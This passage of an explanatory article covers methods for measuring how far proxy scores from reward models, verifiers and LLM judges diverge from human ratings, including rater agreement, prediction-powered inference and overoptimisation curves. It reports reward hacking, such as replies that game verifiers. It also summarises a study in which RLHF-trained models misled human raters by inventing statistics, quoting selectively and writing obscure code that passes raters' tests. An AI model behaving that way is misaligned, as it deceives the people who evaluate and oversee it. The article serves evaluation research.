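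*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the most pessimistic theoretical result. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will do worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that a proxy with little information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. These results don't establish where today's models fall between those extremes. Finding out requires measuring quality at different strengths of optimisation.

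## Measuring the gap on a fixed set of outputs

In the simplest case, an evaluator starts with a fixed set of outputs that have proxy scores, asks people to rate some of them, and compares the ratings with the scores. The evaluator needs a sound way to measure quality at one strength of optimisation before measuring it at several.

### Choosing what to rate

A random sample is enough to estimate the average gap, but it may contain few of the outputs that selection or training would favour. In the earlier example where 1% of replies were exploits, a sample of 50 had a 60% chance of containing none. The evaluator should therefore also sample the highest-scoring outputs, where proxy scores and human ratings may agree least. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares human and model verdicts on systems that write long answers to research questions. The verdicts agreed less when the comparison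 covered only the best systems.

The overall acceptance rate has to weight the extra top scorers by their share of all outputs. Suppose people rate the 100 highest-scoring outputs out of 10,000, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest. They accept 50 of the top scorers and 80 of the others. Pooling all 200 gives 65%, but the top scorers are only 1% of the outputs, so the overall rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 80%, or 79.7%. The 50% is worth reporting separately because it is closer to what users would get from best-of-100 sampling.

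A pass/fail verifier gives every passing output the same score, so it can't identify top scorers. With this kind of verifier, the sample should include failures as well as passes, since some failures may be good answers.

### What the raters see

The rating question should be about what the person wanted. For the photosynthesis request, a good question is "Someone wants to understand photosynthesis in some detail. How well would this reply serve them, from 1 to 10?", with a short description of what a 2, a 6 and a 9 look like. "Is this reply at least 300 words long?" would only repeat the verifier's check, and "Does this reply follow the instructions?" is ambiguous, because the sentence repeated 38 times follows them in a way.

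Wording matters because people can answer some questions much more consistently than others. In *CLARA* (2026), trained raters scored group discussions on several dimensions. They agreed fairly well about conflict (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but no better than chance about compatibility (−0.09).

Raters also need enough information to answer the question. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), 11 computer science PhD students and a model judge rated references from 1 to 5. The judge averaged 4.02 and the students 3.38, and they differed most on whether the references were up to date. Some references didn't clearly show a publication date, so part of that gap came from the students' missing information rather than a fault in the judge.

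Raters should not see the proxy score, the model's name, or whether the model came before or after training. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) finds that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A rater who knows that the reward model gave an output 9.4 already has an expectation of its quality. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) blinded its two readers quite thoroughly. They checked answers independently, without knowing the automatic verdict, why the researchers had picked the item, or what later experiments had found.

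At least two people should rate each output independently, because with a single rating the evaluator can't tell a bad output from a harsh rater. Some purposes need far more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters per item make a comparison between systems dependable. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one data set and from 9 to 20 on another.

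The evaluator should also decide in advance how to combine the ratings, for instance by counting an output as acceptable if its average rating is 6 or more. An evaluator who chooses the cut-off afterwards can easily pick one that produces the gap they hoped for.

### Checking that the raters agree

Raw agreement can be misleading because two raters who accept nearly everything will almost always agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and is defined as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

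Suppose two people each judge ten outputs. Both accept six, both reject two, and they split on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 20%. Of their 20 verdicts, 14 are "accept" and 6 are "reject". Two of those verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 44%. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.44, or about 0.55.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's thresholds, under which agreement scores of 0.80 or more count as reliable and scores from 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. By that standard, these two raters need a clearer question or more practice before anyone relies on their verdicts.

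Alpha can also mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. If two raters both accept nine outputs and split on the tenth, they agree 90% of the time. But 19 of the 20 verdicts are "accept", so chance alone would produce 10% disagreement and alpha is exactly 0. *TS-Skill* (2026) reports a similar pattern in expert reviews of test questions written by three models. The share of questions that at least 80% of reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% for the weakest model to 97.1% for the strongest, while alpha fell. It makes sense to report both raw agreement and alpha.

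For ratings on a scale, the choice between ordinal and nominal alpha also matters. Ordinal alpha counts a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 2, while nominal alpha and the related statistic Fleiss' kappa count them equally. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. They agreed unanimously on correctness for only 55.8% of answers, but ordinal alpha was 0.687 because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, and Fleiss' kappa was lower.

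### Noisy ratings make a good proxy look worse

Many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical ratings. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs rather than differences between people rating the same output. If each source has a variance of 1, the ICC of a single rating is 0.5.

Averaging cancels some of the noise. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Now take a proxy that tracks what people think on average, with a true correlation of 0.9. Its observed correlation with the ratings is 0.9 times the square root of their reliability:

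| Ratings averaged per output | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The proxy is the same in every row. Someone who collected one rating per output would report 0.64 and might well blame the proxy.

An ICC of 0.5 isn't unusually low. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single ratings had ICCs of 0.49 to 0.55, though the averaged ratings were acceptable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses a much larger set of ratings, from 80 trained raters who marked 140 samples of second-language speech. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was 0.371. A perfect scoring program should therefore correlate at only about 0.61 with one rater's marks, but at 0.99 with the average of all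 80.

So an evaluator needs to know how high the correlation could have gone. One way to find out, used in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), is to compare each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores. A proxy that matches that average as well as the left-out rater does is about as good as one more person. Evaluators can also look separately at the outputs on which raters agree, because an overall correlation can hide a machine's errors when the human labels are uncertain, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo judged summaries of code and fell significantly short of the human baseline on the items where people agreed closely, so noisy ratings can't explain the shortfall.

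Random errors in raters' numerical marks cancel out in the average, so they widen the interval around the gap without shifting it. Random errors in accept/reject verdicts do shift the gap, because they don't cancel out. Suppose 5% of the outputs that pass a verifier are bad, and raters misjudge 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. They will reject 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, of the passing outputs, nearly three times the real false-pass rate.

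One remedy is to mix in outputs that are known to be good. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on models' fixes for real software bugs. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. According to LeadDev, they also reviewed human-written fixes that were known to be good. The human-written fixes all passed the tests, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

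That 68% allows a rough correction. If maintainers approved 34% of the AI fixes that pass the tests, then 34/68, or half, of those fixes would be good. This assumes that maintainers never approve a bad fix and are equally strict about good fixes whether a human or an AI wrote them. After adjusting for noise, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing fixes. The fixes METR studied came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

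### Putting scores and ratings on one scale

If the proxy and the raters use different scales, the evaluator has to convert one of them. A linear conversion turns a judge's mark of 0.7 out of 1 into 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.8, on a 1-to-5 scale. The conversion assumes the two scales have comparable endpoints and steps, which is often doubtful. Reducing both scores to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" avoids that assumption but discards the difference between a 6 and a 9 on a 10-point scale.

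Suppose an evaluator takes a random sample of 200 outputs, and two people rate each one from 1 to 10. An output is acceptable if its two ratings average at least 6.

| | Acceptable to raters | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the verifier | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Fails the verifier | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The verifier's figure is 160/200, or 80%, and the raters' is 130/200, or 65%. The gap is 15 points.

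The interval around the gap should account for both verdicts being on the same outputs. Only the outputs where the verdicts differ affect the gap, and there are 40 in one direction and 10 in the other. The standard error is √(40 + 10 − (40 − 10)²/200) / 200, or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points. Treating the two percentages as coming from separate samples would give a needlessly wide interval of about 6 to 24 points.

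The false-pass rate is 40/160, or 25%, with a Wilson interval of about 19% to 32%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a single percentage. It contains the true rates that would make the observed rate unsurprising, so it still works when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 20 passes were bad, the textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

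*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many such methods in simulations of small evaluations. The Wilson method performed best for single percentages, and the Bonett–Price method performed best for paired ones. Bonett–Price adds one output to each of the two disagreeing groups before applying the formula above, and for these 200 outputs it still gives about 8 to 22. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data and are popular in machine learning, were too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 items.

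These intervals don't account for the choice of raters, and a different pair might have accepted 70%. The intervals also assume that outputs are independent, so ten replies to one prompt can't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### What each number hides

The 15-point gap comes from subtracting 10 wrongly failed outputs from 40 wrongly passed ones. If raters had accepted all 40 outputs that the verifier failed, they would have accepted 160 in total and the gap would be zero. But the verifier would be worse than useless, because every output it failed would be good and a quarter of those it passed would be bad.

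The false-pass rate would still be 25% in that case, since it is calculated only from the outputs the verifier passes. It also depends on how good the model is. In this data set, the verifier passes 92% of the acceptable outputs and 57% of the unacceptable ones. If a weaker model produced only 30% acceptable outputs, the same verifier would have a false-pass rate of 59%. Like a large gap, a high false-pass rate may therefore reflect a weak model rather than gaming.

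Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safest, because readers can calculate any of these figures from it. But researchers often report something else.

Correlation measures whether the proxy ranks outputs as people do, and for the 200 outputs it is 0.42. It is useful for deciding whether to pick outputs by their score, but it doesn't show a constant offset. A judge that gives every output exactly one point more than people do has a correlation of 1 and a gap of one point. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) shows how much an offset can matter. For empathy and helpfulness, model judges had intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 with human experts when only the ranking counted, but 0.29 to 0.74 when the marks had to match.

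Win rates like AlpacaEval's can also measure the gap. If a judge model prefers a new model's answers to an old one's 70% of the time and people prefer them 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. Win rates are convenient for proxies without a natural scale because no one has to agree on what a score of 6 means. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and a model can win most comparisons with bad answers if the other model's are worse.

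A standardised difference divides the change in each score by that score's standard deviation. Suppose training raises a reward model's average score from 2.0 to 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0 among the original outputs, and raises human ratings from 6.0 to 6.4, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The proxy has gained 1.5 standard deviations and the ratings 0.2, so the gap is 1.3. This method is often the only practical option for a reward model, but rater noise inflates the spread of the ratings and makes the human gain look smaller than it is. The method also needs a reference set, such as the outputs from before training, because standardising both scores within a single set of outputs makes both averages zero, and therefore the gap as well.

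### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

People might manage to rate 200 outputs, while a model judge can mark 10,000 in an afternoon. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. With n outputs that have both kinds of score and N others that have only the judge's, the estimate of the average human rating is

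(judge's average over the N) − (average of judge's score minus human rating over the n)

The second term is the gap, measured on the outputs that people rated. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N)

Suppose a model judge accepts 140 of the 200 rated outputs, including 124 of the 130 that people accept. It wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects 6, so its gap is 5 points. If it then accepts 72% of 10,000 further outputs, the corrected estimate is 72 − 5, or 67%. The variance of the difference is 22/200 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and the interval is 67% plus or minus 4.6 points.

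The 200 human ratings alone give 65% plus or minus 6.6 points, and it would take about 400 to match the width of the corrected interval. The judge's scores alone would give 72% with a margin of less than one point, but that interval would be centred on the wrong number.

How much PPI helps depends on the proxy. With the verifier from the worked data set, it gains nothing, because the difference between verifier and rater varies exactly as much as the rating itself. More generally, when people have rated only a small fraction of the outputs, plain PPI does worse than the human ratings alone if the proxy's variance is more than twice its covariance with the ratings (Song, Kluger and colleagues, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). This verifier's variance is 0.16 and its covariance is 0.08, so PPI breaks even. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the proxy's scores by a weight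 estimated from the data. The best weight for this verifier is about 0.5, which narrows the margin from 6.6 points to 6.0.

With this weighting, the number of human ratings that the combined data are worth is approximately

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between judge and raters and N is now the total number of outputs. Arawjo gives an example with 30 human ratings, 300 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, which is worth about 47 ratings. As rules of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, dropping the judge if it is below 0.2, and collecting at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition, with 15 as the floor. The verifier's ρ² is 0.18. An evaluator who knows roughly what ρ² to expect can plan ahead, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of human labels that a study needs.

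### Why a judge that agrees with people still needs correcting

Arawjo argues that high agreement with a few human ratings never makes it safe to treat a judge's scores as human when comparing models or conditions, because the judge's bias may favour one of them. Many researchers rely on this kind of check.

One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 real essays on four topics, written by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). The averaged scores of six model judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters' scores, which is conventionally "substantial agreement". Yet a standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges marked one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After a PPI correction using 30 human-rated essays per topic,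 the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

In simulations with marks from 1 to 5, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A better judge can pose a greater risk, probably because its marks contain little random noise, so even a small bias stands out clearly across hundreds of outputs.

A bias in the judge can also hide a real improvement. In an example with synthetic data, a developer tells a model to write more plainly, which makes its answers better but shorter. The judge favours long answers, so it scores the plain version 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale. The corrected estimate, which uses 15 human-rated answers from each version, is that the plain version is 1.43 points better. The judge's agreement with the human marks was 0.83.

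The same distortion may affect comparisons between companies' models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, work produced with GPT models averaged 3.85 from a model judge and 3.52 from people. Work produced with Claude models averaged 3.56 from the judge and 3.40 from people. GPT therefore led by 0.29 points in the judge's ratings and by 0.12 in people's ratings.

PPI corrects for biases that nobody has identified, but only under certain conditions:

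- The outputs that people rate must be a random sample of the ones the judge marked. If people rate only the puzzling cases, or mostly the top scorers, the measured gap is wrong for the rest, although weighting can repair a deliberate oversample.
- Nobody may tune the judge on the outputs used for the correction. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. The judge's errors look smaller on those outputs than they are elsewhere, and the interval comes out too narrow. Arawjo points out that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts.
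- The gap must still apply. A correction measured before further training says little about the outputs afterwards, since training may have moved them towards whatever the judge overrates.
- The human ratings must be sound. PPI moves the judge's average towards what the raters would have said, whether or not the raters are right.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a related correction that can work even when the rated outputs differ somewhat from the rest, under an assumption about the judge. No statistical method can correct ratings that are wrong in the same direction.

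### When the human ratings are wrong

If a model can learn to game a reward model, it can presumably learn to game human raters too, so a small gap between proxy scores and human ratings would prove very little. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object and the GPT-4o update both support this objection.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program. People judged whether each output was correct, on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three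 minutes per question. The 10 programming raters were experienced Python users, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Wen and colleagues trained the raters, dismissed careless ones and paid more for correct judgments.

The reading task used RLHF with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters wrote only two or three simple tests.

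| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, the raters' accuracy ended up below chance. They did not try less hard after training, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly more time on the programs.

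The last column divides by the number of wrong outputs, whereas the false-pass rate divides by the number of passes. The two are easy to confuse when reporting a study. In the worked data set of 200 outputs, the figure calculated as in the last column is 40 of 70, or 57%.

The trained models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original models had often contradicted themselves. The trained models' programs were harder to read and tended to pass the raters' own tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% and was clear enough for the rater to find its mistake.

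The correlations from the programming task show that checking a proxy against human ratings can favour the worse measure. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct, correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

Whether ordinary RLHF causes this is much less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from what it had. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The model therefore had no way to learn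 to answer correctly and could improve its reward only by sounding convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models on purpose, to imitate raters with limited information, but their paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on more than the cuts. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

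The critique undermines the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that careful, well-paid raters approved many wrong outputs, and approved more of them after optimisation. That finding matters most for measurement, and even before training, raters approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the known answers. Correctness then rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved grew far less. This result fits both accounts, since a model gains little from persuasion alone when its reward depends on correctness.

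Later studies also found that people are easy to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 61% of the time on the last question, even though they had noticed it was often wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right.

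*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong, which is a false-pass rate with people as the proxy. This rate was highest when people saw an explanation that only defended the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. This suggests that showing raters the case against an output, as well as the model's argument for it, would be a simple precaution.

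Giving raters more time should also help. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but the raters had three minutes. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. However, Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or compare raters of different ability, so their study doesn't show how much either would improve the ratings.

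Expert raters can catch errors that others miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists reading answers about scientific papers noticed misunderstood principles and conflated technical concepts. They also found that padding hid the central error and made it harder to check. But experts are expensive, and their judgments can be idiosyncratic. The maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the known-good fixes.

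When a task has a checkable answer, ground truth is better than any opinion. An evaluator can run a program on a large set of hidden tests, or look up every quotation in a passage. Many requests have no such answer, but most replies still contain some checkable claims. Evaluators can also include a few outputs with planted errors to measure how many mistakes the raters miss.

Applying these remedies to every output is impractical, but a random sample is enough. Arawjo notes that PPI works with any noisy scorer, including a hurried person. Suppose quick raters accept 78% of 1,000 outputs. They also rate another 100 chosen at random, which experts then re-rate with unlimited time. The quick raters accept 77 of the 100 and the experts accept 62, so the corrected estimate is 15 points lower, at 63%. If the two groups disagree on 21 of the 100, the margin of error is about 9 points either way.

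## Tracking the gap as optimisation gets stronger

A gap measured on one set of outputs applies to only one strength of optimisation. In the earlier example where 1% of replies were exploits, the language model and proxy stayed the same, but the average proxy score exceeded average quality by 0.07 standard deviations for a single reply, 1.64 for the best of 16 and 4.80 for the best of 100.

A large gap isn't always a bad sign. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by a constant still ranks replies correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. It is more useful to know how the gap changes and whether human ratings are still rising.

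### Drawing the two curves

The usual plot shows KL divergence from the original model (d) on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the proxy score and the human rating, each measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, so both curves start at zero.

For best-of-n, d comes from the formula introduced earlier, which has a short derivation. If no two scores tie, a reply that outscores a fraction u of the original model's replies becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm of that ratio over the winning replies is

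d = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | d (nats) | √d | Quality gain with a perfect proxy | Ceiling, √(2d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the qualities of possible replies are independent and normally distributed, no method can raise average quality by more than √(2d) standard deviations. This ceiling is one reason researchers often plot d on a square-root scale, where the early part of the curve is close to a straight line.

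The formula overstates d when many scores tie, as they do with a pass/fail verifier. If the word counter passes 90% of the photosynthesis replies, even best-of-1,000 only picks a passing reply at random, so d can't exceed ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

An evaluator can use one set of replies to a prompt to estimate best-of-n results for every n up to the size of the set. If 64 replies are ranked by proxy score, the top reply wins a random batch of 16 whenever it is in the batch, which happens 25% of the time (16/64). The second reply wins 19% of the time, and so on down the list. Weighting the human ratings by these probabilities gives the expected rating for best-of-16. The 16 highest-scoring replies account for over 99% of the wins at n = 16, so raters can skip most of the others unless the evaluator also wants results for small n.

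For reinforcement learning, the evaluator saves copies of the model during training, samples replies from each to estimate its d, and gives raters the replies from all the copies in shuffled order.

### Summaries that people rated

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an early plot of this kind based on human judgments. The researchers used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They varied the KL penalty to produce a series of models at different distances from the starting point. People then compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters.

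Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of their reward model for this experiment, so it doesn't show where people's preference would peak with the final version. Optimisation that stopped in time still improved the summaries substantially. In the main results, people preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

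They also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap score, than when they used any of their reward models.

A proxy's agreement with people can also change as optimisation gets stronger. ROUGE picked the same summary as a human labeller in about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but in only about 50% of pairs from the optimised model, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model's agreement fell from about 70% to 62%. But two human labellers also agreed with each other less often on the optimised summaries (60%, down from 71%), perhaps because the summaries in each pair had become more alike. A fall in agreement is therefore weak evidence that a proxy has failed unless someone also measures how often people agree with each other.

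### A large reward model in place of people

Collecting human ratings at dozens of points along a curve is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

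The gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit its change from the original model:

- Best-of-n: gain = α√d − βd
- Reinforcement learning: gain = √d × (α − β ln √d)

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the divergence, so their formulas look different from the ones here. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how sharply the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails when the divergence is very close to zero, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated less well.

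The best-of-n curve peaks at √d = α/(2β). If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is at √d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 replies per prompt. The gain there is 0.8 standard deviations, half of what it would be if the initial slope had held. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 replies, the gain falls to 0.6.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

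The curves are averages over many prompts. Single prompts are far more erratic, so a handful of them would not reliably reveal a peak. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten replies by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score of those listed, 0.55.

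Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all sizes and β shrank as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one.

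KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning reached its peak gold score, and then declined, at much higher divergence than best-of-n did. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can affect quality a lot. A safe value of d for best-of-n therefore cannot be used to set a safe value for reinforcement learning. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

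A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller d, much as stopping early would, but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also estimates the gain from retraining the reward model on fresh outputs. If the coefficients stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance √d, the final gold score is higher by β × √d × ln k. Two rounds add 0.69 × β√d and four add 1.39 × β√d, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues report that repeated retraining has diminishing gains in practice. They also report similar declines at high KL for DPO, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

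Gao and colleagues concede that their gold model is not human intent. Their curves measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels differ from what people want. For example, a labeller may choose a reply that only appears to meet the request. Reward models may also resemble each other more than they resemble people. For both reasons, quality as people would judge it after careful thought could peak before the gold score does.

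### Several reward models at once

If a proxy's errors are partly accidents of training, a second reward model may not make the same ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean of the five;
- the lowest of the five;
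- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose that five reward models give one reply scores of 1.5, 1.3, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6, and give an exploit that fools one of them scores of 4.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. The exploit has the higher mean, 1.6 against 1.4. But its lowest score is 0.8, against 1.2 for the other reply, and its mean minus half the variance is 0.87, against 1.39. Both cautious methods therefore choose the other reply.

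Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human labellers disagree about that often. The gold score did not decline with either cautious method under best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. It did decline when they optimised the ensemble's mean score and the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final performance over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

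Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited its improvement.

Like a group of model judges, an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same human choices. The gold model that scored these experiments might have missed such an error too.

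### Newer tests of the curves

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters), proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with clean labels, but a curve in ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

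Their theory also suggests how far a developer can optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with ln M, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify up to 4.6 more nats. For best-of-n, that means up to a hundred times as many replies per prompt. Their guarantee is weaker and supports only about ten times as many replies. The theory doesn't give a starting value, because that value depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which nobody knows in advance. They haven't tested the law with human preferences or with actual training.

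The proxy reward can rise without even an initial gain in quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored replies, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero.

During that run, the researchers tracked the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window, and it stayed near zero. Developers who regularly collect even a small number of trustworthy scores during a run could track the same correlation. In this case, it would have given them reason to stop long before the run ended.

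### PACE: forecasting the gain before optimising

All of these curves require someone to optimise first and measure afterwards. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a forecast that uses only human ratings of ordinary outputs. They call it PACE, for Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion, and its formula is

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

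This has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with B in the place of −β. To calculate the coefficients, write j for an output's average human rating minus the overall average, and z for its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. Then

A = √2 × average of (j × z)

B = average of (j × z²) − ⅔ × average of (j × z) × average of z³

A measures how well the proxy lines up with human ratings. It equals √2 times the correlation between the two times the standard deviation of the ratings. B measures how the curve bends. Its first term is negative when outputs with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. Its second term corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have different forecasts.

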